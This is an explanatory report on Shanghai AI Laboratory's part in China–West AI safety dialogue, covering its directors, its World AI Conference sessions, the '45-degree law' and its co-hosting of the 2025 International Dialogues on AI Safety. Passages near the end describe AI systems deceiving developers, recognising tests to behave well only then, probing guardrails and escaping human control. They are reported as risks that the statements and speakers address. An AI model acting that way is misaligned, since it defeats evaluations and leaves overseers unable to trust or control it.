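# Shanghai AI Laboratory as a Convener of International AI Safety Dialogue

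## The laboratory, its sponsors and the kind of dialogue it joins

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, usually shortened in English to Shanghai AI Lab or SHLAB, is a state-backed Chinese research institute that builds and tests large AI models. Since 2024 it has also taken part in talks between Chinese and foreign scientists about the dangers of advanced AI. Its researchers have spoken at such meetings in Italy and Singapore, and it co-hosted one in Shanghai in July 2025. That month, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe AI risks.

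Foreign scientists and officials have reason to look for a Chinese counterpart of this sort. China was absent in November 2024 when AI safety institutes (bodies that research and test advanced models, usually for a government) from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network. The *Profile* by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China, called the laboratory "undoubtedly an important player" whatever arrangement Beijing settled on. It advised Europeans to engage with the laboratory, partly because the EU's own AI Office had less technical depth.

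The laboratory's sponsor is a government that competes with several of the countries whose scientists attend the meetings. Such a sponsor can provide rooms, money and access to officials, but it may also have views on who is invited and what they discuss. How far each of these applies to the laboratory depends on what it did at each meeting, so names, dates and roles need some care.

### Founding and directors

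The laboratory dates from 11 July 2020, the closing day of the third World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) reports that the acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it at a ceremony that also included investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan. The city launched an industry association, an open AI lab and an "empowerment center" alongside it. The laboratory thus began as one item in a package of industrial policy, and the article does not mention safety or foreign dialogue.

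The laboratory's director in its early years was Tang Xiao'ou, a computer-vision researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) who had founded the AI company SenseTime. The report by He names no director, so Tang's exact starting date is uncertain, but he held the post by 6 January 2021, when, according to CUHK, he signed a collaboration agreement with the university on the laboratory's behalf. Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab Releases OpenXLab* also names him as head. He died on 15 December 2023, aged 55.

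Zhou Bowen succeeded Tang, but sources disagree about when. His Tsinghua University faculty page, *Bowen Zhou*, lists him as director and chief scientist from 1 April 2024, while MERICS says he has been in charge "since July". The April date is the better one. MERICS also mentions his "inaugural speech" at WAIC in July 2024 and may have mistaken his first major public appearance for his appointment. Two news outlets, Xinmin Evening News (2024) and 郑 (2024) in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, already gave him the title when the conference opened on 4 July, so a July appointment would have had to fall in the first few days of the month. The April date is three and a half months after Tang's death.

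Zhou came from industry, after fourteen years at IBM, where he became chief scientist of the Watson Group, and four at the Chinese retailer JD.com. He has a doctorate from the University of Colorado. He was still director in July 2026, when he gave an interview reported in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (范 and 江, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*). The laboratory moved into safety diplomacy soon after he arrived. At WAIC 2024 he argued for shifting investment towards safety research and, according to MERICS's summary, treated safety as a global public good.

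The city and national governments both back the laboratory. Shanghai created it, and local officials are still involved. The government of Xuhui, a Shanghai district, co-organised the laboratory's plenary at WAIC 2025, where a vice mayor spoke. Its rank, however, is national. In recruitment material, Shanghai AI Laboratory has called itself a "national-level new-type research institute", and 范 and 江 refer to it as part of the country's national-level strategic scientific force. Chinese authorities promote "new-type" institutes alongside universities and the older academies, and Shanghai alone had registered 36 by the time STCSM, the city's science and technology commission, issued its 2025 report. The "national-level" label is evidence of the laboratory's status, but it does not show how much of its money comes from Beijing.

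### Institutes with similar names

Shanghai has several AI institutes with easily confused names. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (上海期智研究院) is a separate research institution. STCSM lists its work on privacy-preserving computing, autonomous driving, computer architecture and medicine, and its partners, which include Huawei, Tencent and the carmaker Li Auto.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute is harder to tell apart from the laboratory, since their English names differ only in the last words. According to South-South Galaxy's directory entry *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the government of Minhang District, the Lingang Group and SenseTime founded the institute. It serves as a think tank and helps bring AI into local industry. SenseTime probably adds to the confusion, because Tang founded the company and also directed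 the laboratory. The Chinese names are a more reliable guide, because the laboratory is a 实验室 ("laboratory"), whereas Qi Zhi and the Research Institute are each a 研究院 ("research institute").

The city and Fudan University set up the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science in 2023, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory also works on AI for science, and both institutions have presented research platforms at WAIC.

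### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, whose representatives speak for their states and can commit them. One example in AI is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described it as intergovernmental (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had established the dialogue and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026,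 from the Russian state agency Sputnik). A research institute could not promise such a channel, because only a government can commit to using it.

Track II means talks between people who hold no government office, or who do not speak for one. Participants cannot bind anyone, but they can try out ideas, get to know one another and publish recommendations that officials may later pick up. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which senior scientists from several countries meet behind closed doors. Another is a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that Concordia AI co-hosted alongside WAIC 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. It ran under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The workshop took place fourteen months before Washington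 and Beijing agreed on an incident channel. There is no evidence that it influenced them, but the overlap in subject illustrates what Track II is for.

Track 1.5 dialogue falls between Track 1 and Track 2, with officials attending informally alongside non-officials. Clear examples in AI are harder to find, partly because such meetings seldom get publicity. The nearest one around the laboratory's events came shortly before WAIC 2025, when Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about loss of human control over AI, met Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining. Chen is a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-strong leadership body. Hinton was joined by the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference reports that the two sides discussed how to balance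 development with safety. The meeting fits Track 1.5 imperfectly, because Chen received his guests as Party secretary rather than in a private capacity, and the authorities issued an official account afterwards.

Staff of a state-backed laboratory don't fit this scheme perfectly. They are scientists, not diplomats, so their meetings with foreign professors count as Track II. Yet Zhou is also vice chairman of an AI standardisation committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to his Tsinghua page, and the institute he runs owes its existence to a municipal government. A foreign participant might reasonably worry that someone in his position is less free to speak than a university professor, but might also welcome the connection, because a point made to Zhou can reach a ministry more directly. Both reactions seem justified, but the meeting is still not a negotiation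 between governments.

### The conference, the dialogues and two partner organisations

Most of the laboratory's convening happens at WAIC, which is part exhibition and part policy conference. The event has quickly gained political weight. China's premier attended in 2024 and 2025, after years in which no official of that rank came, and *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that Xi Jinping gave the opening address in July 2026. Many organizations hold sessions there. The 2025 conference included 16 forums on AI safety and governance, by Concordia AI's count, and a forum on frontier AI and agents on 19 July 2026 drew about twenty experts and policymakers, according to CRI's *AI 안전 거버넌스 성과 상하이서 집중 발표* (2026).

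IDAIS began in 2023 under leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. Participants sign a statement at the end of each meeting. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025.

Concordia AI works on AI safety in China and on exchange between Chinese and foreign experts. It publishes detailed English accounts of Chinese safety policy, including the fullest account of WAIC 2025. It has also co-written work with the laboratory, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Its favourable judgements of the laboratory therefore come from a partner, but its reports of who spoke and who organised what are specific enough to check.

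The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that first appeared at the AI summit in France in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. At WAIC 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said that its founders had set it up "with the support of the government". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably gave this support mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and pointed to a tension between this aim and Beijing's more immediate priority of economic growth through AI.

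### Five roles

A convener decides who comes to a meeting, what they discuss and under what rules, and provides the venue or the money. An institution can attend a meeting, and feature prominently in news about it, without doing any of this. Judging the laboratory's influence requires distinguishing five roles.

A sole host makes all of these decisions and is solely responsible for them. The laboratory is not the sole host of any of the dated events below.

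The laboratory co-hosted IDAIS in July 2025, sharing decisions with the other hosts. Outsiders usually find it hard to tell which host proposed a guest or removed a subject, so they can assign credit or blame for the guest list only loosely. Several of the laboratory's scientists also signed the closing statement, but their signatures were personal endorsements, separate from the laboratory's role as host.

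At WAIC 2025, a conference run by others, the laboratory organised the Scientific Frontiers plenary with the Xuhui government and the Global Artificial Intelligence Academic Alliance. Zhou used the session to announce safety projects, although most of it dealt with frontier research and AI for science. CnAISDA ran the plenary on development and safety, held the same day. News items that mention the laboratory, WAIC and safety together make it easy to credit the laboratory with that plenary by mistake.

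The laboratory co-wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. Co-authors shape a text and don't need to hold a meeting to do it. The framework gives Chinese and foreign experts something concrete to debate, but it gave the laboratory no say in who takes part.

Zhou and his colleague Lu Chaochao both spoke as invited guests at meetings that others arranged. Zhou spoke at the IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024, which the Safe AI Forum organised, and Lu spoke on a panel on risk assessment in Singapore in April 2025. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) cites the two appearances as evidence that Chinese ideas are "promoting global AI safety governance". The article, which comes from a state news service, is good evidence that Zhou and Lu were there and of what they talked about, but much weaker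 evidence of whether they changed anyone's mind.

Membership of an association and the chair of a standards group are different again because they last beyond any one meeting. The table lists them under their own names.

| Date | Event | The laboratory's part |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2020 | Shanghai's acting mayor unveils the laboratory at the third WAIC | New institute |
| 6 January 2021 | Collaboration agreement with the Chinese University of Hong Kong | Signatory, through Tang Xiao'ou |
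| 1 April 2024 | Change of director | Zhou Bowen takes over |
| 4 July 2024 | WAIC 2024 | Keynote speech by Zhou |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Invited guest: talk by Zhou |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA appears at the AI summit in France | Member of the network |
| April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | Invited guest: Lu Chaochao on a panel |
| 22–25 July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Co-host |
| 26 July 2025 | Scientific Frontiers plenary, WAIC 2025 | Co-organiser of the session |
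| July 2025 | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Co-author, with Concordia AI |
| March 2026 | China's AI safety standards group | Chair |
| July 2026 | WAIC 2026 | Launch of a research platform; press interviews by Zhou |

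## Its sessions at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2024 to 2026

WAIC, where the laboratory holds its sessions, is a state-owned conference. Xinhua's *The 2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) lists that year's joint hosts as six central ministries and commissions, including the Foreign Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, along with the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Shanghai government. Shanghai seems to be the real owner. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), a podcast interview with two analysts of Chinese technology policy, has a segment headed "Shanghai's baby" that contrasts WAIC with the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the internet regulator runs. The Shanghai government also founded the laboratory, which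 probably helps explain why its sessions are so prominent in the programme.

### Layers of the programme

The main forum (主论坛) comes directly after the opening ceremony. Concordia AI describes it as effectively an extension of the ceremony, with the backing of several ministries. The plenary sessions rank below it. In 2025 there were two, on scientific frontiers and on development and safety, both on the first day. The three leading forums in 2024 also covered scientific frontiers, along with global governance and industrial development. The remaining sessions are smaller forums, of which there were over 100 in 2025. Xinhua expected more than 140 forums in 2026. China also holds a ministerial meeting during the conference, which in 2025 brought in more than 30 other countries and international organisations.

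The layers differ in tone as well as rank. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, wrote about the 2026 event in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. In the building where leaders spoke, across the street from the crowded exhibition hall, officials and academics "used careful language on stage". The smaller forums she attended went further into how to govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

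Chinese events often divide responsibility for a session among three kinds of body. A guiding body (指导单位) lends its authority, a host (主办) owns the event, and an organiser (承办) runs it. At the laboratory's 2026 session, the science ministry was the guiding body, WAIC's organising committee was the host and the laboratory was the organiser. Other institutions have organised WAIC forums on similar terms. *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents* (Huang, 2021) records that the committee's office hosted that forum in 2021, Tongji University organised it, and a Shanghai vice mayor spoke there.

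Under this arrangement the laboratory can shape a session considerably, but it has a ministry and a committee above it. The credits don't show who approves the speakers. It seems likely that the laboratory proposes names and that the ministry and committee could object, but outsiders can't tell whether they ever have.

### State leaders at the opening

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the conference in 2024, and Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance at the ceremony. Li returned in 2025 and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reports that his audience included more than 1,200 guests from more than 30 countries and regions.

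Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi Jinping's 2026 keynote address was his first in-person appearance at WAIC. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand also attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). By then, Li's proposal had become the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with 29 founding members.

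According to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing for DigiChina, Xi's speech also contained his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She added that it was unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (whether a system's aims match those of its makers) in the way that foreign safety researchers do. The speech still matters to the laboratory because a Chinese scientist who talks to foreigners about losing control of AI can now point out that the country's leader has used the same phrase in public.

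But the rise in rank has a drawback. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, saw the 2026 conference as an open effort by Beijing to recruit friends outside the West. Foreign scientists who accept the laboratory's invitations therefore take part in an event that serves Beijing's diplomatic aims, whatever they say on stage.

### The 45-degree law, 2024

Zhou Bowen's best-known contribution to these conferences is what he called the "45-degree law", the idea that AI safety should advance in proportion to AI capability. He first presented it at WAIC in July 2024 and returned to it in the closing remarks of a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI (2024) held at the conference on 5 July.

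The name comes from a diagram with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A straight line rises from the corner at 45 degrees, so safety and capability increase equally along it. A developer whose models lie below the line has let capability outpace safety, while one whose models lie above it has more protection than those models currently need and may have held back useful work. Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, told the same forum that the two should advance at a ratio of about one to one. Zhou also suggested adding a yellow line for early warning and a red line that developers must not cross.

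A slope of 45 degrees has a meaning only if both axes use the same unit, and capability and safety have no common unit. If safety is scored from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 10, a 45-degree line becomes a line of about 84 degrees, though nothing about the models has changed. A developer who is free to choose the scales can place any history on the diagonal, provided that both quantities rose throughout. Without agreed scales, the law rules out only letting safety stand still or decline while capability grows, which is sensible but much weaker than requiring a 45-degree slope.

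"Advancing hand in hand" is also ambiguous about what a developer should do if safety starts well behind capability. It could mean that the two should advance in equal steps from then on, which would preserve the gap, or that safety should grow faster for some time to return to the diagonal. The panel on safety research at Concordia AI's forum, which included a scientist from the laboratory, agreed that existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe. If so, the choice between these readings matters a good deal.

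At the same event, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University proposed giving 10% of AI research and development to safety, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third. Wang's ratio would mean half if applied to money, more than either professor suggested, so Wang was probably describing progress rather than budgets. Spending is a poor measure of safety because a developer can spend a great deal and learn little, but it can be counted. Zhou's call to balance investment between capability and safety did not include a figure.

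The law is still useful as diplomacy. Coordinating development and safety is a constant theme of Chinese policy, and the law turns it into a picture that foreign scientists can understand and debate. Huo Fupeng, the planning official who spoke at the Development and Safety plenary in 2025, cited the law as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety. The coloured lines are more useful than the diagonal, because a threshold for one danger needs only a measure of that danger. The laboratory later built its risk framework around such thresholds.

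### Speaking at other people's forums

Concordia AI, not the laboratory, hosted the 5 July forum, and Concordia staff moderated the panels. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks. Four people from the laboratory spoke. Shao Jing, who led its large-model safety team, sat on the research panel and predicted that risks would intensify in specialised fields such as science. Qiao Yu, an assistant director, described the laboratory's safety evaluations. Wang explained the 45-degree law in the session on guidance for developers, and Zhou closed the day.

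Qiao's panel was the most direct exchange with a foreign counterpart. He appeared with Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading American AI companies. Both men called for international cooperation on testing, and Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that a term like "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing to everyone. The speakers in the last part of the forum, on international governance, included Xue Lan of Tsinghua and researchers from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, but nobody from the laboratory. So in 2024 the laboratory's staff took part mainly as technical experts.

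### The Scientific Frontiers plenary, 2025

On 26 July 2025, the laboratory ran a plenary on frontier AI jointly with Xuhui District and the Academic Alliance. According to Concordia AI, the speakers included a Shanghai vice mayor, a vice minister from the science ministry, and China's climate envoy.

Its main attraction for an international audience was Geoffrey Hinton, who held a public dialogue with Zhou. The district's account, published by the Shanghai Municipal Government as *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025), calls the dialogue "thought-provoking" but doesn't record what either man said. Hinton's public speeches at the conference focused heavily on loss of control, so it is reasonable to suppose that the subject came up. He had come to Shanghai for the scientists' meeting that the laboratory co-hosted just before WAIC. Richard Sutton, a winner of the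 2024 Turing Award and a founder of reinforcement learning, was another guest.

In his keynote Zhou returned to the idea of proportion, proposing five levels of general AI, L1 to L5, each with a safety standard. At L4, which he called "Architect", a system can exceed 99% of human experts in many domains, and Zhou argued that such a system should have evolutionary reflective capabilities to keep it safe. Discrete levels improve on the smooth diagonal because an assessor can check whether a model has reached a given level and has the matching safeguard. The L4 safeguard, however, is itself a capability. A system that can reflect on its own behaviour might use that ability to correct its mistakes or to hide them, and an assessor could not tell which from the scale as Concordia AI summarised it.

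He also announced a group of safety projects called SafeWork. Besides the risk framework, these were a project on formally verifying code that AI agents write, a platform for training safer reasoning models, and a model trained this way.

Safety took up an estimated tenth to a fifth of the plenary programme, and AI for science perhaps a third to a half. The remainder went to models, robots and infrastructure. The laboratory released results in seven areas, including scientific discovery platforms, robotics and computing. Only one, "security technology architectures", covered safety. (The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so the English label can mislead.) Neither of the two roundtables had safety as its theme. One was on the synergy of science and AI, and the other on moving from digital to physical intelligence. The safety estimate also includes part of Zhou's keynote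 and some of the Hinton dialogue. These estimates count items rather than minutes, so they could be well off. But the district government, which had reason to stress industry, and Concordia AI, which was looking for safety, described the session's emphasis in much the same terms.

On the same day Zhou was also on the main forum's programme, as a guest on a panel with Andrew Yao, Craig Mundie, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins.

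### The Science Frontier Forum, 2026

On 17 July 2026 the laboratory organised the successor to this plenary, and safety took up much more of it. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026), a report on the forum in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, gives roughly equal space to a discussion on AI and science and another on who should set the boundaries of AI safety.

Zhou's keynote was on science. He said that success rates on a set of programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88%, while the best models had been stuck at around 3% on end-to-end scientific discovery tasks for 18 months. He explained that a programmer can check code within seconds, whereas an experiment may take months and usually fails. He then launched a research platform, 书生·端砚. 谢 (2026), in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*, lists among its main features a "trusted security" mechanism, under which the platform keeps records of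 each step, has several agents check one another's results, and computes locally where it can to keep data confidential. These are useful protections for a scientist's data and results, but they have little to do with the severe risks that bring foreign safety researchers to Shanghai.

All five panellists in the science discussion came from other Chinese laboratories. The safety discussion was more international. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, spoke by video. He warned of serious danger if people used AI recklessly or for the benefit of a few, and he urged countries to treat misuse as a shared security problem. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus described three stages of safety. In the first, people do no harm because they fear punishment; in the second, the algorithms make harm impossible; and in the third,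 the system has no wish to do harm. He said most work so far has stayed at the first stage. Gao Xinbo, president of Xidian University, argued that adding patches and guardrails to a finished model no longer works, because a model that can reason and plan may learn where the guardrails are weak and deceive its overseers.

The sharpest exchange concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, said he leaned strongly towards openness in principle but accepted that some knowledge is dangerous once it spreads. Sören Mindermann of Cambridge argued that the question was how to open models. He wanted developers to remove the knowledge most relevant to causing pandemics from training data, and cloud providers to check users' identities before giving them high-risk capabilities.

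Open source is a current political issue in China. Xi reaffirmed the country's commitment to it in his speech the same day, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China. The laboratory thus hosted a foreign speaker, Mindermann, who proposed limits on a policy Xi had just endorsed. This is modest evidence of openness, because Mindermann's position was moderate and Xi himself called for stronger rules and risk monitoring. Hosting a speaker who attacked the policy outright would have been stronger evidence.

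### Zhou's other appearances in 2026

Zhou also gave the closing summary at the main forum on the afternoon of 17 July. According to Jiemian News, he said that AI can act on people's behalf but cannot bear responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over agency faster than they can verify AI. He also said that this boundary is where human self-understanding begins.

His remark about verification is a better rule than the 45-degree law. It limits delegation to what people can check, however fast capability grows, whereas the law set a ratio between safety and capability. Anyone deploying an agent can apply the rule by asking whether they can tell if the agent did the job properly. Measurement remains a problem, because a year of autonomous research is much harder to verify than a short computer program, but the rule doesn't require anyone to put safety and capability on the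 same scale. In an interview with 范 and 江 two days later, Zhou moved back towards the older picture. He said development and safety are less like a tug-of-war than like climbing a mountain, where each step up must find firm ground and fear of falling is no reason to stop.

On 19 July he spoke at Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists him as a speaker alongside Bengio, Xue Lan, the American social scientist Alondra Nelson and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy. They discussed open models, AI systems that improve themselves, and global governance. Concordia AI also released an updated risk-monitoring platform at the forum. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and according to *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (关, 2026), it tracks more than 80 models from 16 companies.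 At its own event two days earlier, the laboratory had instead launched a tool for scientists.

### Does the laboratory host WAIC's safety forums?

Set side by side, the sessions of these three years do not bear out the claim that the laboratory hosts WAIC's safety forums.

| Date | Session | Organiser | The laboratory's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | Concordia AI | Four speakers, including Zhou |
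| 26 July 2025 | Main forum | WAIC's state hosts | Zhou on a panel |
| 26 July 2025 | Scientific Frontiers plenary | The laboratory, Xuhui District, the Academic Alliance | Co-organiser |
| 26 July 2025 | Development and Safety plenary | CnAISDA | Member of the association |
| 17 July 2026 | Main forum | WAIC's state hosts | Zhou's closing summary |
| 17 July 2026 | Science Frontier Forum | The laboratory, under the science ministry and the organising committee | Organiser |
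| 18 July 2026 | From Consensus to Action | Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and partners | Not an organiser |
| 19 July 2026 | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | Concordia AI | Zhou among the speakers |

Concordia AI counted 16 safety and governance forums in 2025 and 15 in 2024. The laboratory's 2025 plenary might be one of the 16 on a generous definition, but most of it was about other things. The count is also imperfect, because Concordia AI runs one of these forums each year and whether a session is "about safety" is a matter of judgement. Even so, an error of two or three either way wouldn't make the laboratory the main host. The near-identical totals also suggest that the amount of safety discussion did not grow between the two years when the Premier attended, although the new plenary on development and safety gave the subject a more prominent place.

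The record for 2024 is less complete. Concordia AI names no organiser for that year's Scientific Frontiers forum, so the laboratory may have had a larger part in it than the table shows. Judging by its title, the forum would still have been a science session.

Concordia AI and Tsinghua's I-AIIG both run safety and governance forums at WAIC. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes an event on 18 July that the institute organised with an international governance association and a hub of the United Nations University. More than 300 representatives of governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society attended. The event came closer to an international dialogue on governance than anything the laboratory has organised at WAIC.

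The laboratory controls a prominent science session, within limits that its official partners set, and in 2026 it gave about half of the discussion there to safety. A place in this session can be worth more to a foreign safety researcher than one at a specialised forum, because the audience includes officials and scientists who would not have come to hear about loss of control. But that opportunity depends on the laboratory choosing to give time to safety, and the 2025 programme shows that it may prefer other topics.

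## Co-hosting the International Dialogues on AI Safety, July 2025

In the four days before WAIC 2025 opened, the laboratory co-hosted the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety, a closed meeting that ended on 25 July, the day before the laboratory's science plenary. The meeting's subject, AI systems that deceive their developers and may escape human control, was much narrower than the plenary's.

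### The host and its Shanghai partners

Calling the laboratory a co-host is fair shorthand, but it suggests a more equal role than the organisers describe. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the laboratory. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Forum, which supports the whole series. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a Californian safety organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024.

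The Qi Zhi Institute had been involved in the series longer than the laboratory. Its dean, Andrew Yao, convened the first dialogue in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. The laboratory had sent people to only one earlier meeting, in Venice.

Published accounts show which people each partner sent, but not what else it contributed. Zhou Bowen attended for the laboratory and Yao for Qi Zhi, and researchers from both signed the closing statement. Local partners often find the venue and help with invitations and visas, so the two Shanghai institutes may have done this, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether they contributed money. IDAIS states that the Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs, but that rule would not exclude Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is a state-backed institute rather than a company.

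The only evidence that the laboratory helped convene this meeting is the word "partnership". It probably did help, since organisers seldom name a partner that does nothing.

### Who came and who signed

The organisers named eight prominent participants: Yao, Russell, Zhou, Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Robert Trager of Oxford. IDAIS lists 32 signatories to the statement, 15 of them based in China. Some signatories came from companies, including Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

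Hinton signed the statement from the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names him among those attending. But Concordia AI thought that his trip in July 2025 was his first to China. He probably joined the Beijing meeting remotely, since NetEase's *WAIC 2025* explains that a bad back had long kept him from travelling.

Two people from the laboratory, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, signed in Shanghai. IDAIS lists both as "Research Scientist". The affiliation printed beside each signatory's name identifies the person but does not commit the employer.

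Zhou's name is not on the list of signatories, nor is it on the statement from the Venice dialogue, where he also spoke. The heads of other partner institutions did sign. Three current or former leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) signed in Beijing, the president of the Berggruen Institute signed in Venice, and Yao signed in Shanghai.

Zhou may have had to leave early, but that explanation is less convincing for two meetings than for one. More likely, he preferred to leave signing to his staff because a director's signature looks like an institution's. Ties to the state cannot fully explain his decision, because Wei Kai and Hu Naying also signed, and both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated body that advises on policy and helps to set standards. Foreign participants were able to meet with the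 director but did not get his public agreement.

### What the Shanghai Consensus asks for

The participants called their statement the Shanghai Consensus. Its Chinese title translates roughly as "ensuring the alignment and human control of advanced AI systems, to safeguard human wellbeing". It is separate from the Shanghai Declaration, which Chen Jining announced at WAIC in 2024, and from the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that grew out of an April 2025 conference. The signatories made three demands.

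The first is that developers of advanced models provide safety assurance. IDAIS summarizes this as mandatory, rigorous evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring, both before and after release. NetEase's article adds third-party testing, disclosure and a means of shutting systems down. Assurance puts the burden of proof on developers to show that a system is safe, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous. The Venice signatories had already proposed "Safety Assurance Frameworks" in 2024.

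Deception makes assurance harder to provide. An evaluation is informative only if a system behaves in the test much as it will in use. If the system can recognise a test and behave well during it, a good result means little, and a developer who relies on it may be wrong in good faith. This is a strong reason to monitor systems after release, when they have real opportunities to misbehave. The laboratory builds large models itself, so the demand for assurance would apply to it as well as to the American companies that usually come up in such discussions.

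The second demand is for global red lines on behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Shanghai red lines concern actions that AI must never take. Most of the red lines that the Beijing signatories proposed sixteen months earlier would instead have prohibited developing systems with certain capabilities, such as the ability to copy or improve themselves without human approval or to help people make weapons of mass destruction.

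This change is significant because a ban on a capability can stop a developer from building a system at all, whereas a ban on an action lets the developer build it and keep it under control. A ban on actions is easier for companies and governments to accept, especially governments that want both development and safety. It is weaker in one respect, since a system that has never crossed a line may still be able to, and its first violation could be serious. Inspectors can test for an ability in advance if the system does not hide it, but a disposition to act is harder to test for because it depends on the situation.

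Verification also requires governments to trust tests done in other countries, or to admit inspectors. The international body the signatories propose would work on this problem, but IDAIS's summary does not specify who would belong to it or what would happen to a country that refused access.

The third demand is for investment in systems that are safe by design, which means building safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. Zhou had been making a similar argument since 2024, when, according to Xinhua Silk Road, he called at WAIC for safety to be a core principle of design throughout development. Russell and Bengio, two of the founders of the series, have also long argued for systems whose safety follows from how they are built. The resemblance therefore shows that Zhou's position was within the mainstream of the meeting, but not that the laboratory influenced the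 demand.

### Deception in the statements from Oxford to Shanghai

Andrew Yao argued that Shanghai was well placed to become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports his remarks and describes the Shanghai Consensus as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the dialogue series' own earlier statements contradict that description. The new element in Shanghai was the claim about existing systems.

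The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the signatories' warning of a serious risk that future systems might escape human control. The signatories also mentioned that frontier systems produce compelling misinformation, which people can use to deceive the public. This is a different problem from a system misleading its own developers.

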